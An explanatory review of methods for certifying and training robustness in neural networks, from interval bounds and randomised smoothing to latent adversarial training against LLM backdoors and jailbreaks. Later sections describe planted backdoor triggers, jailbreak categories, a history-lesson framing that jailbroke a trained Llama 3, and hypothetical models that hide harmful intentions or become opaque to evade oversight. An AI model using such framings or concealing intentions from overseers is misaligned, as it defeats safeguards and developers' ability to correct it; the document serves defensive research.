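Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as we like and has nearly exact interval bounds. IBP's looseness therefore doesn't limit which functions a network can represent. A different network could compute almost exactly |x₁ − x₂| and let IBP certify the limit of 1.5, but the theorem doesn't show that training would find such a network.

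### Mixing bounds with attacks

Early IBP training was unstable, so developers started with a region of size zero and enlarged it over hundreds of passes through the data. CROWN-IBP stabilizes the early stages by using intervals for the inner layers and the tighter CROWN bound for the final output, then gradually switches to intervals alone.

More recent methods combine the upper bound with an attack. SABR first runs PGD to find a bad input, then computes interval bounds over a small box around that input instead of over the whole region. In the small network, the worst input is (1, 0), and a box there with sides of 0.1 gives a bound of 1, which is exactly right. But if the attack had stopped near (0.5, 0.5), the bound would have been only 0.2, so SABR's bound is not a proof about the whole region.

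MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the two losses,

α · (IBP upper bound) + (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input).

With α = 0 this is ordinary adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure IBP training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) calls such losses "expressive" because changing α moves them continuously between an attack and a bound. The average may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value is not a proof either. The proof comes from a verifier, which runs after training for up to ten or twenty minutes on each image and splits cases as in the example above.

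The newest methods also train the network to imitate a teacher, a network of the same design already trained with PGD. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT trains the new network to give the same probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on the originals, while lowering the IBP bound. De Palma's CC-Dist instead trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features.

### How accurate are certified networks?

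Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no allowed change alters the label. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned the older methods by automatically searching over their settings. The table combines their results for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with Melis and colleagues' figures for AD-CERT and SortNet, and De Palma's for CC-Dist. Pixel changes are again on a 0-to-255 scale. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and the last row uses ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

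| Images | Largest pixel change | Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 2 | IBP | 69.2% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 2 | CROWN-IBP | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR10 | 2 | SABR | 80.2% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 2 | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 2 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR10 | 8 | IBP | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 8 | MTL-IBP | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 8 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
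| CIFAR10 | 8 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | IBP | 32.1% | 21.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1 | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 14.1% |

For small changes, the newer methods are clearly better than plain IBP. For changes of up to 8, the size most adversarial training uses, well-tuned IBP and AD-CERT differ by half a percentage point, which is about as much as results vary between repeated runs. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that interval-based methods have made little progress at this size since they first appeared. The best result in that group comes from SortNet, which uses a different kind of network.

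Some of the apparent progress between methods came from differences in tuning, as Rice and colleagues had found with early stopping in adversarial training. Retuning CROWN-IBP raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR10 by about six points and its clean accuracy by about five. The reported figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, results got worse for every method they tested on CIFAR10 with changes of up to 2.

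Attacks and proofs together settle whether a certified network is robust on almost every image. With changes of up to 8, AD-CERT's network resisted AutoAttack on 36.7% of images and had proofs for 35.8%, so only about 1% were left undecided. The problem is low accuracy, as the network misclassifies nearly half of ordinary CIFAR10 images.

### Networks with a limit built in

Some architectures make the proof easy by limiting how fast the output can change. Suppose a classifier answers yes when f(x) is positive and no when it is negative, and f can change by at most K for each unit of distance the input moves. If f(x) = 3 and K = 1, then no change to the input smaller than 3 can alter the answer. K is called a Lipschitz constant, which Bubeck and Sellke also used to study robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of these networks, notes that once K is known, each certificate takes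 only one run of the model.

Feed-forward networks built from standard layers have a Lipschitz constant, but attention layers, which most language models use, do not. Finding a constant small enough to be useful is hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but for ten layers with a constant of 2 each, that bound is 1,024, which makes the certified distance tiny. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, so that each layer has a constant of exactly 1.

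Ordinary gradient steps make a matrix stop being orthogonal, and correcting this used to take so much computation that most such networks had at most 32 million weights. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep the matrices very close to orthogonal by using a short approximation that is accurate when steps are small, and they remove the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also proved that a filter sliding over a single channel of an image, with the edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign, so they replaced the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels with shifting some channels sideways or up and down.

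With this design, they trained networks with one to two billion weights on ImageNet and raised certified accuracy by up to eight percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks. These seem to be the largest networks with non-probabilistic certificates by late 2026. The certificates still cover only a narrow range of changes. The eight-point gain was for changes with a straight-line length of 1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads such a change evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, each value moves by less than one of the usual 255 brightness steps.

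Other constraints are even easier to build in. If we replace the small network's output with the smaller of h₁ + h₂ and 1.5, the specification holds for any weights, so no verification is needed. Like any safe fallback, this needs a rule that a program can check from the input and output. Robustness can't be checked this way, because a single input and output don't show whether a nearby input would get a different label.

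### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier, but it does not provide certainty. The system adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can only slightly change how often the classifier gives each answer.

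Cohen and colleagues worked out the exact limit in 2019. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has probability at least p > ½ on noisy copies. Then no change to the input shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the system estimates p from samples. Suppose σ = 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer. Then, with 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.9931, so the certified distance is 0.5 × 2.46 ≈ 1.23. Doubling this distance with the same noise would require about 17 million copies that all get the same answer. More noise also extends the distance, but it makes the images harder to classify.

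The certificate applies to the vote, so the deployed system has to run the classifier many times on each input. Jovanović and colleagues note that this makes smoothing unsuitable for some applications. De Palma adds that smoothing works best when the specification limits the straight-line length of a change. It is less effective against an attacker who can change every pixel a little.

### Rules for whole regions of input

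Engineers often want guarantees that cover whole ranges of inputs rather than small changes to an example. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network takes readings such as the distance, angle and speed of another aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One specification is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is dangerously close. This must hold for every combination of readings in certain ranges, including combinations unlike any in the training data.

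Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write such rules as "for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))". The condition P restricts x to a box, with a lower and upper limit on each component, or to a combination of boxes. The requirement Q can combine statements about the output using "and", "or" and "not". They argue that this form suits controllers because developers usually want to forbid unsafe actions rather than prescribe one correct action. It also suits language better than a norm ball does, since the ball around one sentence's embedding may not contain any other sentence.

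To train on Q, they use a differentiable logic, a set of rules for translating logical formulas into numbers, to turn it into a loss. In one such logic, a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), which is zero when the statement is true and grows with the violation. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of such numbers is zero only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is. Suppose a vehicle near an obstacle must slow to 2 metres per second or turn by at least 30 degrees. At 5 metres per second with a 20-degree turn, the loss is (5 − 2) × (30 − 20) = 30, and training can lower it by reducing the speed or sharpening the turn.

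The choice of logic affects what a network can learn during training. One logic scores truth from 0 to 1 and takes the minimum for "and". If two requirements score 0.2 and 0.7, raising the second to 0.9 leaves the combined score at 0.2. Flinkow and colleagues cite proofs that no differentiable logic can have all the properties researchers want.

These losses can also express requirements unrelated to safety. In an image classifier with a hundred classes, a formula about the combined probability of "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman" can train the network to treat mistaking a man for a boy as a smaller error than mistaking him for a bicycle.

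Flinkow and colleagues add the logical loss to the ordinary one and use a version of PGD to find the worst input in the box. This extends adversarial training to a much wider range of specifications, but a verifier still has to supply any proof. They tried the method on a controller for a gliding drone. Interval bounds can start from the same boxes, but they are usually much looser because a box that covers all dangerous positions of an aircraft is far larger than a ball around one image.

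Specifications like those for ACAS Xu seem to be about the most complex that verifiers have proved, and each ACAS Xu network has only 300 hidden neurons.

### Repairing a network until the verifier finds nothing

Training can also include a verifier. In counterexample-guided repair, the verifier searches for an input that violates the specification. The repair step then adjusts the weights to correct that input and all those found earlier, while keeping the ordinary loss as low as possible. The two steps alternate, as in adversarial training, but the verifier's search is exhaustive, so the loop ends only when the verifier has proved that no violations remain.

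Counterexample-guided repair may not stop. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) worked out conditions under which it must stop.

| Model and specification | Verifier returns | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, linear specification | The worst violation | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, linear specification | The worst violation | Yes |
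| Neural network, bounded set of inputs | The worst violation | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded set of inputs | The worst violation | No |
| Any of these | Any violation | No |

For linear models, the worst violation is always at a corner of the allowed set of inputs. There are finitely many corners, and each stays corrected once the repair step has corrected it, so the loop has to end. For a neural network, the worst input can be anywhere in the set and can move after each repair, so this argument no longer guarantees that the loop ends.

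Boetius and colleagues use a simple model to show why it matters which violation the verifier returns. The model outputs θ − x for x between 0 and 1, the output must never be negative, and θ should be as small as possible. The right answer is θ = 1. Suppose θ starts at 0 and the verifier returns x = 1/6. The repair step raises θ to 1/6, just enough to correct that input. The verifier then returns 1/4, 3/10, 1/3, and so on, always below ½. Every repair succeeds, but θ also stays below ½, so inputs near 1 are never corrected. If the verifier had returned the worst violation, x = 1, one repair would have been enough.

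This theoretical weakness did not matter much in practice. The experiments included an aircraft network and a digit-reading network. On these two, repair usually finished sooner when the verifier stopped at the first violation, because finding the worst one took so long. On the digit network, it was faster still to run a PGD-style attack first and call the verifier only when the attack found nothing. However, the networks were small, and some repairs failed.

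Even a loop that must eventually stop could take impossibly long if each repair corrects only one input, as might happen with the strings that Jane Street's network accepts. In that network, the repair would have to change the hash computation or how the network uses it.

### Is exact verification too hard?

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Each ReLU that could be on or off may double the number of cases to check, so 100 of them can produce about 10³⁰ cases. Alex's solvers got stuck on a problem of this kind.

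But the theorem is about arbitrary networks, and developers can choose which network to train. De Palma compared a PGD-trained teacher with a CC-Dist student of the same seven-layer design on CIFAR10, with changes of up to 2. The teacher resisted AutoAttack on 73.3% of the test images, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the 500 images it tried. The student resisted on 70.7%, and the verifier certified 64.4%. The student's training made an intractable verification problem manageable, but its clean accuracy was seven points lower than the teacher's. With changes of up to 8, it was 23 points lower.

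Longer verification does not help much once a network has had certified training. Kaulen and colleagues' SABR networks for CIFAR10 took 1,585 hours to verify with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 227 hours without changing which networks offered the best balance of clean and certified accuracy.

If a valid proof covers a region, no input in that region can cause a violation, even if a dishonest trainer planted a backdoor. This is consistent with Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors, which let a network's owner make any input fail with a change inside the region. If an efficient verifier could certify the clean version of a network, it could also distinguish that version from the backdoored one, and the backdoor would be detectable. A training method that allows such backdoors therefore cannot also produce networks that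 an efficient verifier reliably certifies. Ruling out these backdoors requires training a different sort of network, and so far such networks have been less accurate.

Where no such network is good enough, developers can give up on proof and estimate how likely a violation is.

### What if nobody can write the specification?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection in a comment on Christiano's 2018 post, that nobody knows how to write "cause no serious harm" as a formula. A verifier needs an exact statement about the numbers going into and out of a network. "The label does not change" is such a statement, but whether a plan or a piece of code does serious harm depends on what happens in the world after the model outputs it.

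Correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, so one option is to learn the specification. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that future systems should start from partial specifications and learn the rest from people's feedback. If the learned specification is a neural network detector, the requirement becomes that the detector's score stays below a threshold for every input. The model and the detector together form one larger network, so in principle the same bounds apply.

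But the proof would then be about the detector's score, not harm. As in adversarial training, the model could still produce harmful outputs that the detector misses, but here it would also be certified, which may make people more likely to stop looking for failures.

The other reply is that partial specifications are still worth proving. This is convincing for aircraft controllers and other control systems, where experts can state many unsafe actions as ranges of numbers and the system must always act. It is less convincing for a chatbot, because a filter can usually check any rule simple enough to write as a formula about one request and its reply, and the chatbot can refuse whenever the check fails. Most harms that a filter misses are ones that nobody can yet write down for a verifier either.

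## Can a model be trained against a failure without finding the input?

Verifiers can rule out failures that nobody has found, but only for rules that someone can write as a formula. Relaxed adversarial training is a proposal for other rules. It still trains the model against an attacker, but the attacker only has to describe an input on which the model fails, rather than produce one.

### Describing the input

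Christiano's standard example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that was published as a challenge to codebreakers. Nobody has published the primes, so even an attacker who understands the model perfectly can't write the input that makes it misbehave. But the model can check any proposed factors by multiplying them, so it will recognise the right ones if they appear. The input can still be described in one line, as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048".

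Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. Evan Hubinger developed the idea at OpenAI, with Christiano's guidance, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). One of his examples is a model that misbehaves when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2019 nobody knew whether such a proof existed, whereas the factors of RSA-2048 certainly exist.

Christiano set two requirements for pseudo-inputs. A good model must be able to behave acceptably on all of them without much difficulty, and an attacker must be able to find one on which a bad model fails. "An input that contains X" is a suitable description, but "an input that would make this model want to kill everyone" assumes the failure, so even a safe model would fail on it.

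### Hubinger's penalty

Hubinger's version does not need a list of permitted descriptions, because it weights each description by how likely it is to come true. Let M be the model, x an input it meets in use, α a description that is true of some inputs and false of others, and C(M, x) the statement that M behaves unacceptably on x. The penalty is

P(α(x)) · P(C(M, x) | α(x)),

and the attacker looks for the α that makes it largest. The first factor is the probability that an input in real use fits the description. The second is the probability that the model misbehaves on an input that fits. If one input in a million will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and the model would misbehave on 90% of those, the penalty is 0.9 in a million. A description that assumes the failure does little harm to a safe model's score, because almost no real input fits it.

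The product is the probability that an input both fits the description and causes misbehaviour, so it is never more than the model's total probability of misbehaving. The two are equal if the description covers every failure. The description "any input at all" always does, so in principle the attacker could give it every time. A specific description is useful because it makes the estimate easier. Judging what a model would do with the factors of RSA-2048 is simpler than judging whether it would ever misbehave.

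Developers could compute this penalty at every step, so multiplying it by a large number would change the weights even if the failing input never appeared in training.

But nobody knows how to compute the second factor in general. The usual method is to collect inputs that fit the description and count the failures, which doesn't work here because nobody can produce even one such input. Hubinger suggests getting the estimate from an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can consult the model and inspect its internal workings. The amplified version should know about every condition that the model can recognise, and a condition that the model cannot recognise should not affect the model's behaviour. Researchers are also working on ways to estimate small probabilities from a network's weights, which might provide the second factor. The first factor requires a forecast of future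 inputs, though a rough one is often enough.

This overseer is built from the model it judges, so it could misbehave too. Hubinger proposes using an older copy that developers already trust. If a problem appears, the overseer searches later versions for the point where the problem began, and training restarts from just before that point.

The most critical condition, in his view, is that some capable model is transparent enough for the overseer to become confident that it is safe. An overseer that can't understand a model should remain uncertain about its safety, and would then penalise safe but opaque models as well as dangerous ones. Training on any such estimate is also risky, because a model can lower its penalty by becoming harder to read instead of safer.

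Some failures have no trigger to describe. Suppose a model misbehaves at random, with the probability that maximises its chance of behaving well on all n training inputs and then misbehaving at least once on m real ones. Hubinger calculates that this model will misbehave at least once in use with probability m/(m + n), which is one half when m = n. Keeping the risk low would require far more training inputs than real ones, which he considers hard to achieve.

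### Changing the activations instead

In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Adam Jermyn (2022) proposed a form of relaxed adversarial training that needs no probability estimate. The attacker changes the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce while processing an input. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 must have some internal signal that it has seen them. If the attacker can switch on that signal directly, it doesn't need to factor the number, and training can then correct the resulting behaviour.

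Formally, we split the network at some layer into a first part f, which turns the input into activations, and a second part g, which turns the activations into an output. Latent adversarial training, or LAT, has the objective

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

This is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues with the change δ added to the activations instead of the input. Activations can change by small amounts even in a language model, so the inner search can use PGD.

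Jane Street's hash network illustrates this well, although nobody seems to have tried LAT on it. Its last neuron adds up sixteen numbers, each 1 for a matching byte of the hash and 0 otherwise, and subtracts 15. For an ordinary text, all sixteen are usually 0. An attacker who can move them a straight-line distance of ε does best by raising them all equally, which raises the sum by 4ε. With ε = 4, the sum is 16 and the network outputs 1, although nobody has inverted MD5. If training then changes the 15 to 16, the network outputs 0 on "bitter lesson" and on every other text with the same hash, including those that nobody can find.

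A smaller bound would leave the failure in place. With ε = 3, the sum reaches only 12 and the attack fails. With ε = 3.8, the sum reaches 15.2 and the attack succeeds, but training can block it by raising the 15 to 15.2. The real password would still produce 16 − 15.2 = 0.8.

A commenter on Jermyn's essay raises this problem for RSA-2048. If the signal is very large when the input contains the factors, a small change can't reproduce it. The attacker would have to make small changes to many earlier neurons that together produce the signal, and that might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggests limiting the total size of the changes, so that the attacker can make a few large ones or many small ones.

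An attacker with too much freedom is also useless. If a model must never output the word "kill", an attacker that controls the last layer can always force the word out, whatever the model has learned. Jermyn would therefore keep the attacker out of the last few layers, limit the size of each change, and let it alter perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer. The first rule would stop the attacker from reaching the switch in Jane Street's network, which is at the very end, so developers would have to inspect those layers in some other way.

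### Attacks with no particular target

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested whether LAT can correct failures that developers don't know about. Their attack is untargeted, meaning it pushes the activations in whatever direction most raises the loss on a good example. They planted eight backdoors in each model, trained it further on data without the triggers, and compared LAT with adversarial training and with random changes to the activations.

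LAT did best on an ImageNet classifier, where it gave the best combinations of robustness and accuracy on clean images. It improved the area under the curve of these combinations by 68% more than adversarial training did, both on 18 types of attack absent from training and on backdoors triggered by a patch. For backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the image, the advantage was only 1.5%. Adversarial training on small pixel changes made most versions of the network more vulnerable to the 18 unfamiliar types of attack.

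The gains on text were much smaller. On Redwood's injury data, LAT's advantage over training on perturbed embeddings was about 1%, both for attacks written by people and for backdoors.

The team then implanted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, each a keyword that triggered a nonsensical string, and tried to remove them using two sets of training data. LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding attacks with one dataset but worse with the other. Since the backdoors were the same, the result seems to depend on the rest of the training data. With some settings, every method, including random changes to the activations, strengthened the backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues had seen adversarial training have a similar effect on their sleeper agents.

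### Attacks on embeddings

A targeted attack is a search for changes that produce a particular bad output. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) applied such attacks to the embeddings of harmful requests, taking ten steps to make a chosen harmful answer more likely. Training then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, while a separate loss on ordinary conversations keeps the model useful.

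An embedding attack takes far less computation than searching through text. R2D2, the method introduced with HarmBench, runs the network forwards or backwards about 2,570 times to build one attack, while an embedding attack takes 20 runs. Xhonneux and colleagues put the difference in computation over a whole training run at a factor of 299.

The robustness partly carried over to real text. When another language model revised the prompts, attacks on the chatbot Zephyr succeeded 10% of the time after embedding training and 40% after R2D2. With a variant called CAPO, Phi-3-mini resisted every attack in the main tests. However, the tests used only 40 harmful requests, and with the basic method, revised prompts still often worked on Phi-3-mini and Mistral. The robustness depended on the attacks used in training, since the same fine-tuning without them produced none.

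Choosing varied prompts is still important. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly blunt commands, and the R2D2 model learned to refuse that style. It refused "Tell me a story" but explained how to build a bomb when asked politely. Xhonneux and colleagues saw some of this in their own models, although these refused far fewer harmless requests. A small change to the embeddings of a blunt command probably doesn't turn it into anything like a polite question.

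Standard tests can miss this kind of damage because many leave out the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat. A model may answer questions normally without that formatting but refuse most requests with it.

### Targeted attacks on deeper layers

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used targeted attacks on deeper layers as well as on embeddings. The table shows how three versions of Llama-3-8B performed against four kinds of jailbreak and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

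| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Prompts revised by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Gradient-based search through text | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of bad answers, plus gradient search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

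Training with the attacks took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. In the team's tests on Llama 2, R2D2 took 6,558 times as much. The table does not separate the effect of the latent attacks from that of the embedding attacks, but on Llama 2 the combination had the best average robustness. In another comparison, training with untargeted attacks protected against some jailbreaks about as well as training with targeted ones, but did much worse against others.

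The trained Llama 3 model was difficult but not impossible to jailbreak by hand. One prompt that worked presented a question about making Molotov cocktails as part of a school history lesson.

### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors from five language models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret keyword. They trained the models without using the keywords. Their method combined direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, with latent attacks that pushed the model towards harmful answers.

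A reward model then scored the replies, with higher scores for safer ones. The table shows the average scores for three of the backdoors.

| Trigger | Before removal, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |

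DPO alone left much of the harmful behaviour in place and strengthened one of the other backdoors. Adding LAT greatly weakened all five backdoors and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. This is the best evidence so far that training on internal states can weaken a backdoor whose trigger the developers don't know.

LAT weakened the backdoors but did not remove them. After LAT, the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" still lowered the score by almost four points, about half as much as it had originally. Training on another team's guesses at the triggers raised the score with that trigger slightly, to 0.69.

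The evidence from Sheshadri and colleagues does not support their suggestion that LAT solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. They did not test it on the models from that paper. They also knew roughly what the backdoors in their own tests did, and had examples of harmful text to use as targets for the attack. A developer who suspects a backdoor but does not know what it does would have to guess at a target or use untargeted attacks, which have a mixed record.

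LAT may also hide an ability without removing it. The team trained models to forget dangerous knowledge about biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of that material. This restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. The team says its results support, but do not confirm, the idea that LAT removes the harmful circuitry. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) looks for a related effect, a change in how the model represents refusal.

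### Activations that no input produces

The main objection to training on embeddings also applies to LAT, because a perturbed activation may not correspond to any real input. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so most of the activations near a real one are impossible in practice. Training may therefore make the model less useful by correcting failures that cannot occur, and still miss real failures whose activations are outside the bound.

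Casper and colleagues accept that many of these states are unreachable, but argue that this is why LAT can help with failures nobody has found. A model that behaves well for every activation within the bound also behaves well on every real input whose activations are within it, and nobody has to know which activations are real. To avoid wasting effort on absurd states, they keep each perturbed activation within the range of values seen in the current batch. This limits each value separately, so it still allows combinations that no input could produce.

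Embedding attacks provide some evidence for their argument. Xhonneux and colleagues let each embedding move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, which is probably too little to reach another token. Almost none of the perturbed prompts would then correspond to real text, yet training on them made text attacks less successful. Across a few versions of the model Gemma, the losses under embedding attacks and under a gradient-based text attack had a correlation of 0.99, but these are too few models to show that the relationship holds generally. Chen and colleagues also found that embedding training did not work well against prompt injection.

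Embedding training can make a model much less useful. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang applied it to six models. The table gives results for four of them before and after training. Answer quality is how often a judge model preferred a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Gradient-based attack succeeds | Revised prompts succeed | Answer quality |
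|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |

Mistral became much harder to attack but almost useless by this measure, while Qwen kept most of its quality. The experiments do not show how much of the drop in quality came from training on impossible embeddings. To find out, researchers would have to compare this training with training against an equally strong attack that uses only reachable embeddings.

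Fu and Wang also proved a theorem that links the two kinds of robustness. It concerns a simplified transformer that learns a linear rule from N examples in its prompt. An attacker can change M of the examples by up to ρ each. After training with embedding changes of up to ε, the error under attack is at most on the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a constant. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If the matrix stays the same, a larger ε in training lowers this limit on the error from attacks on real inputs.

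However, the theorem does not address the main objection. Its inputs are continuous vectors with at least as many coordinates as the embeddings, so if the smallest singular value is above zero, every possible embedding comes from some input. The theorem helps to explain why small changes to embeddings can improve robustness to changes in the input, but it does not show that a language model benefits from training on embeddings that no input produces.

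Another response to the objection is to include some real text attacks in training. Zhang and colleagues, who give more weight to successful embedding attacks, describe MixAT, a 2025 method that does this in about the same running time as using embedding attacks alone. They also cite evidence that training on adversarial suffixes (strings added to the end of a prompt) of one length protects against much longer ones, and that the protected length grows as the square of the training length. This would let developers train on short attacks, which take less computation to find.

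A model may also defeat the latent search, as some image classifiers defeat one-step attacks. Another commenter on Jermyn's essay asks whether LAT would push a model towards internal workings that are harder to attack instead of towards safer behaviour. Jermyn agrees that LAT creates this pressure, but hopes that real robustness is easier to learn. He thinks LAT has to begin early in training, while any switch between good and bad behaviour is still simple enough to find, and that it can't fix a model that is already skilled at deception.

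### Choosing the layer and the bound

There is no accepted rule for choosing which layer to perturb or how much. Casper and colleagues got their best results on language models by perturbing a layer near the start of the network, layer 3 of 24 in one model and layer 4 of 32 in another. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four, spread evenly through the network. Both teams chose the size of the perturbations by trial and error. Casper and colleagues say that the size has no clear meaning and that LAT needs more careful configuration than adversarial training.

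The bound has a large effect. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with bounds from 0.00125 to 0.3 times the average embedding length. They also varied a setting that controls how far the model can move from its original behaviour. The models ranged from very robust with no useful ability to slightly more useful than the original and less robust.

Fu and Wang tried to improve this trade-off by adding a penalty that makes the singular values of the embedding matrix more equal, as their theorem suggests. On Vicuna, answer quality rose from 36.7% with ordinary embedding training to 65.1%, though most attacks succeeded slightly more often. On Llama 3.1, answer quality fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. Varying the penalty's strength made no consistent difference, so the experiments give only weak support for the theory. Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation, as in *Efficient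 LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026).

Trial and error also requires a way to measure success, which developers don't have when they don't know the trigger. Casper and colleagues could compare settings because they had planted the backdoors themselves. Developers could tune LAT on planted backdoors too, but LAT affected the same backdoors differently when Casper and colleagues changed the training data. Settings that remove a planted backdoor may therefore not remove the unknown one.

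## Can training reduce the probability of a failure that has never been seen?

Latent adversarial training does not measure how likely the remaining failures are. If developers could estimate that probability without finding a failure, they could check whether training had worked and also train the model to lower the estimate.

Researchers call this problem low probability estimation. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a detector C that outputs 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the task is to estimate

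P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), with x drawn from D,

when the probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

### An attacker who chooses a distribution

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how developers could train on such an estimate. An attacker adjusts D to make violations more likely, and the developer adjusts M to make them less likely:

min over M of max over D of P( C(M(x)) = 1 ).

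Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which D contains a single input. An attacker with unlimited computation would gain nothing from a wider distribution, because the worst single input is at least as bad as any mixture of inputs. A wider distribution helps when the attacker cannot find that input. The attacker then needs only a distribution that includes some failures, however rare, and a way to estimate their probability.

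A red team can supply such a distribution. The Alignment Research Center points out that the team's procedure for writing attacks has some probability of producing a failing input, even if the team has never produced one. If the estimate of that probability changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can lower it.

The Center hopes that even a rough estimate could distinguish a model that hides harmful intentions from a harmless one. The former would occasionally mistake a test for real use and act on those intentions. A harmless model would almost never produce a catastrophic plan by accident, because such plans are complicated.

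### Multiplying small probabilities

The Center gives a simple example of how an estimate can be possible when sampling is not. Suppose the detector flags an output only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and they are independent. The probability of a violation is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Seeing one violation would take about 10¹⁸ random samples. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million, a million for each, but gives only a rough figure because each condition occurs about once per million samples. With 100 million samples per condition, the product of the three estimated probabilities would typically be within about 17% of the true value.

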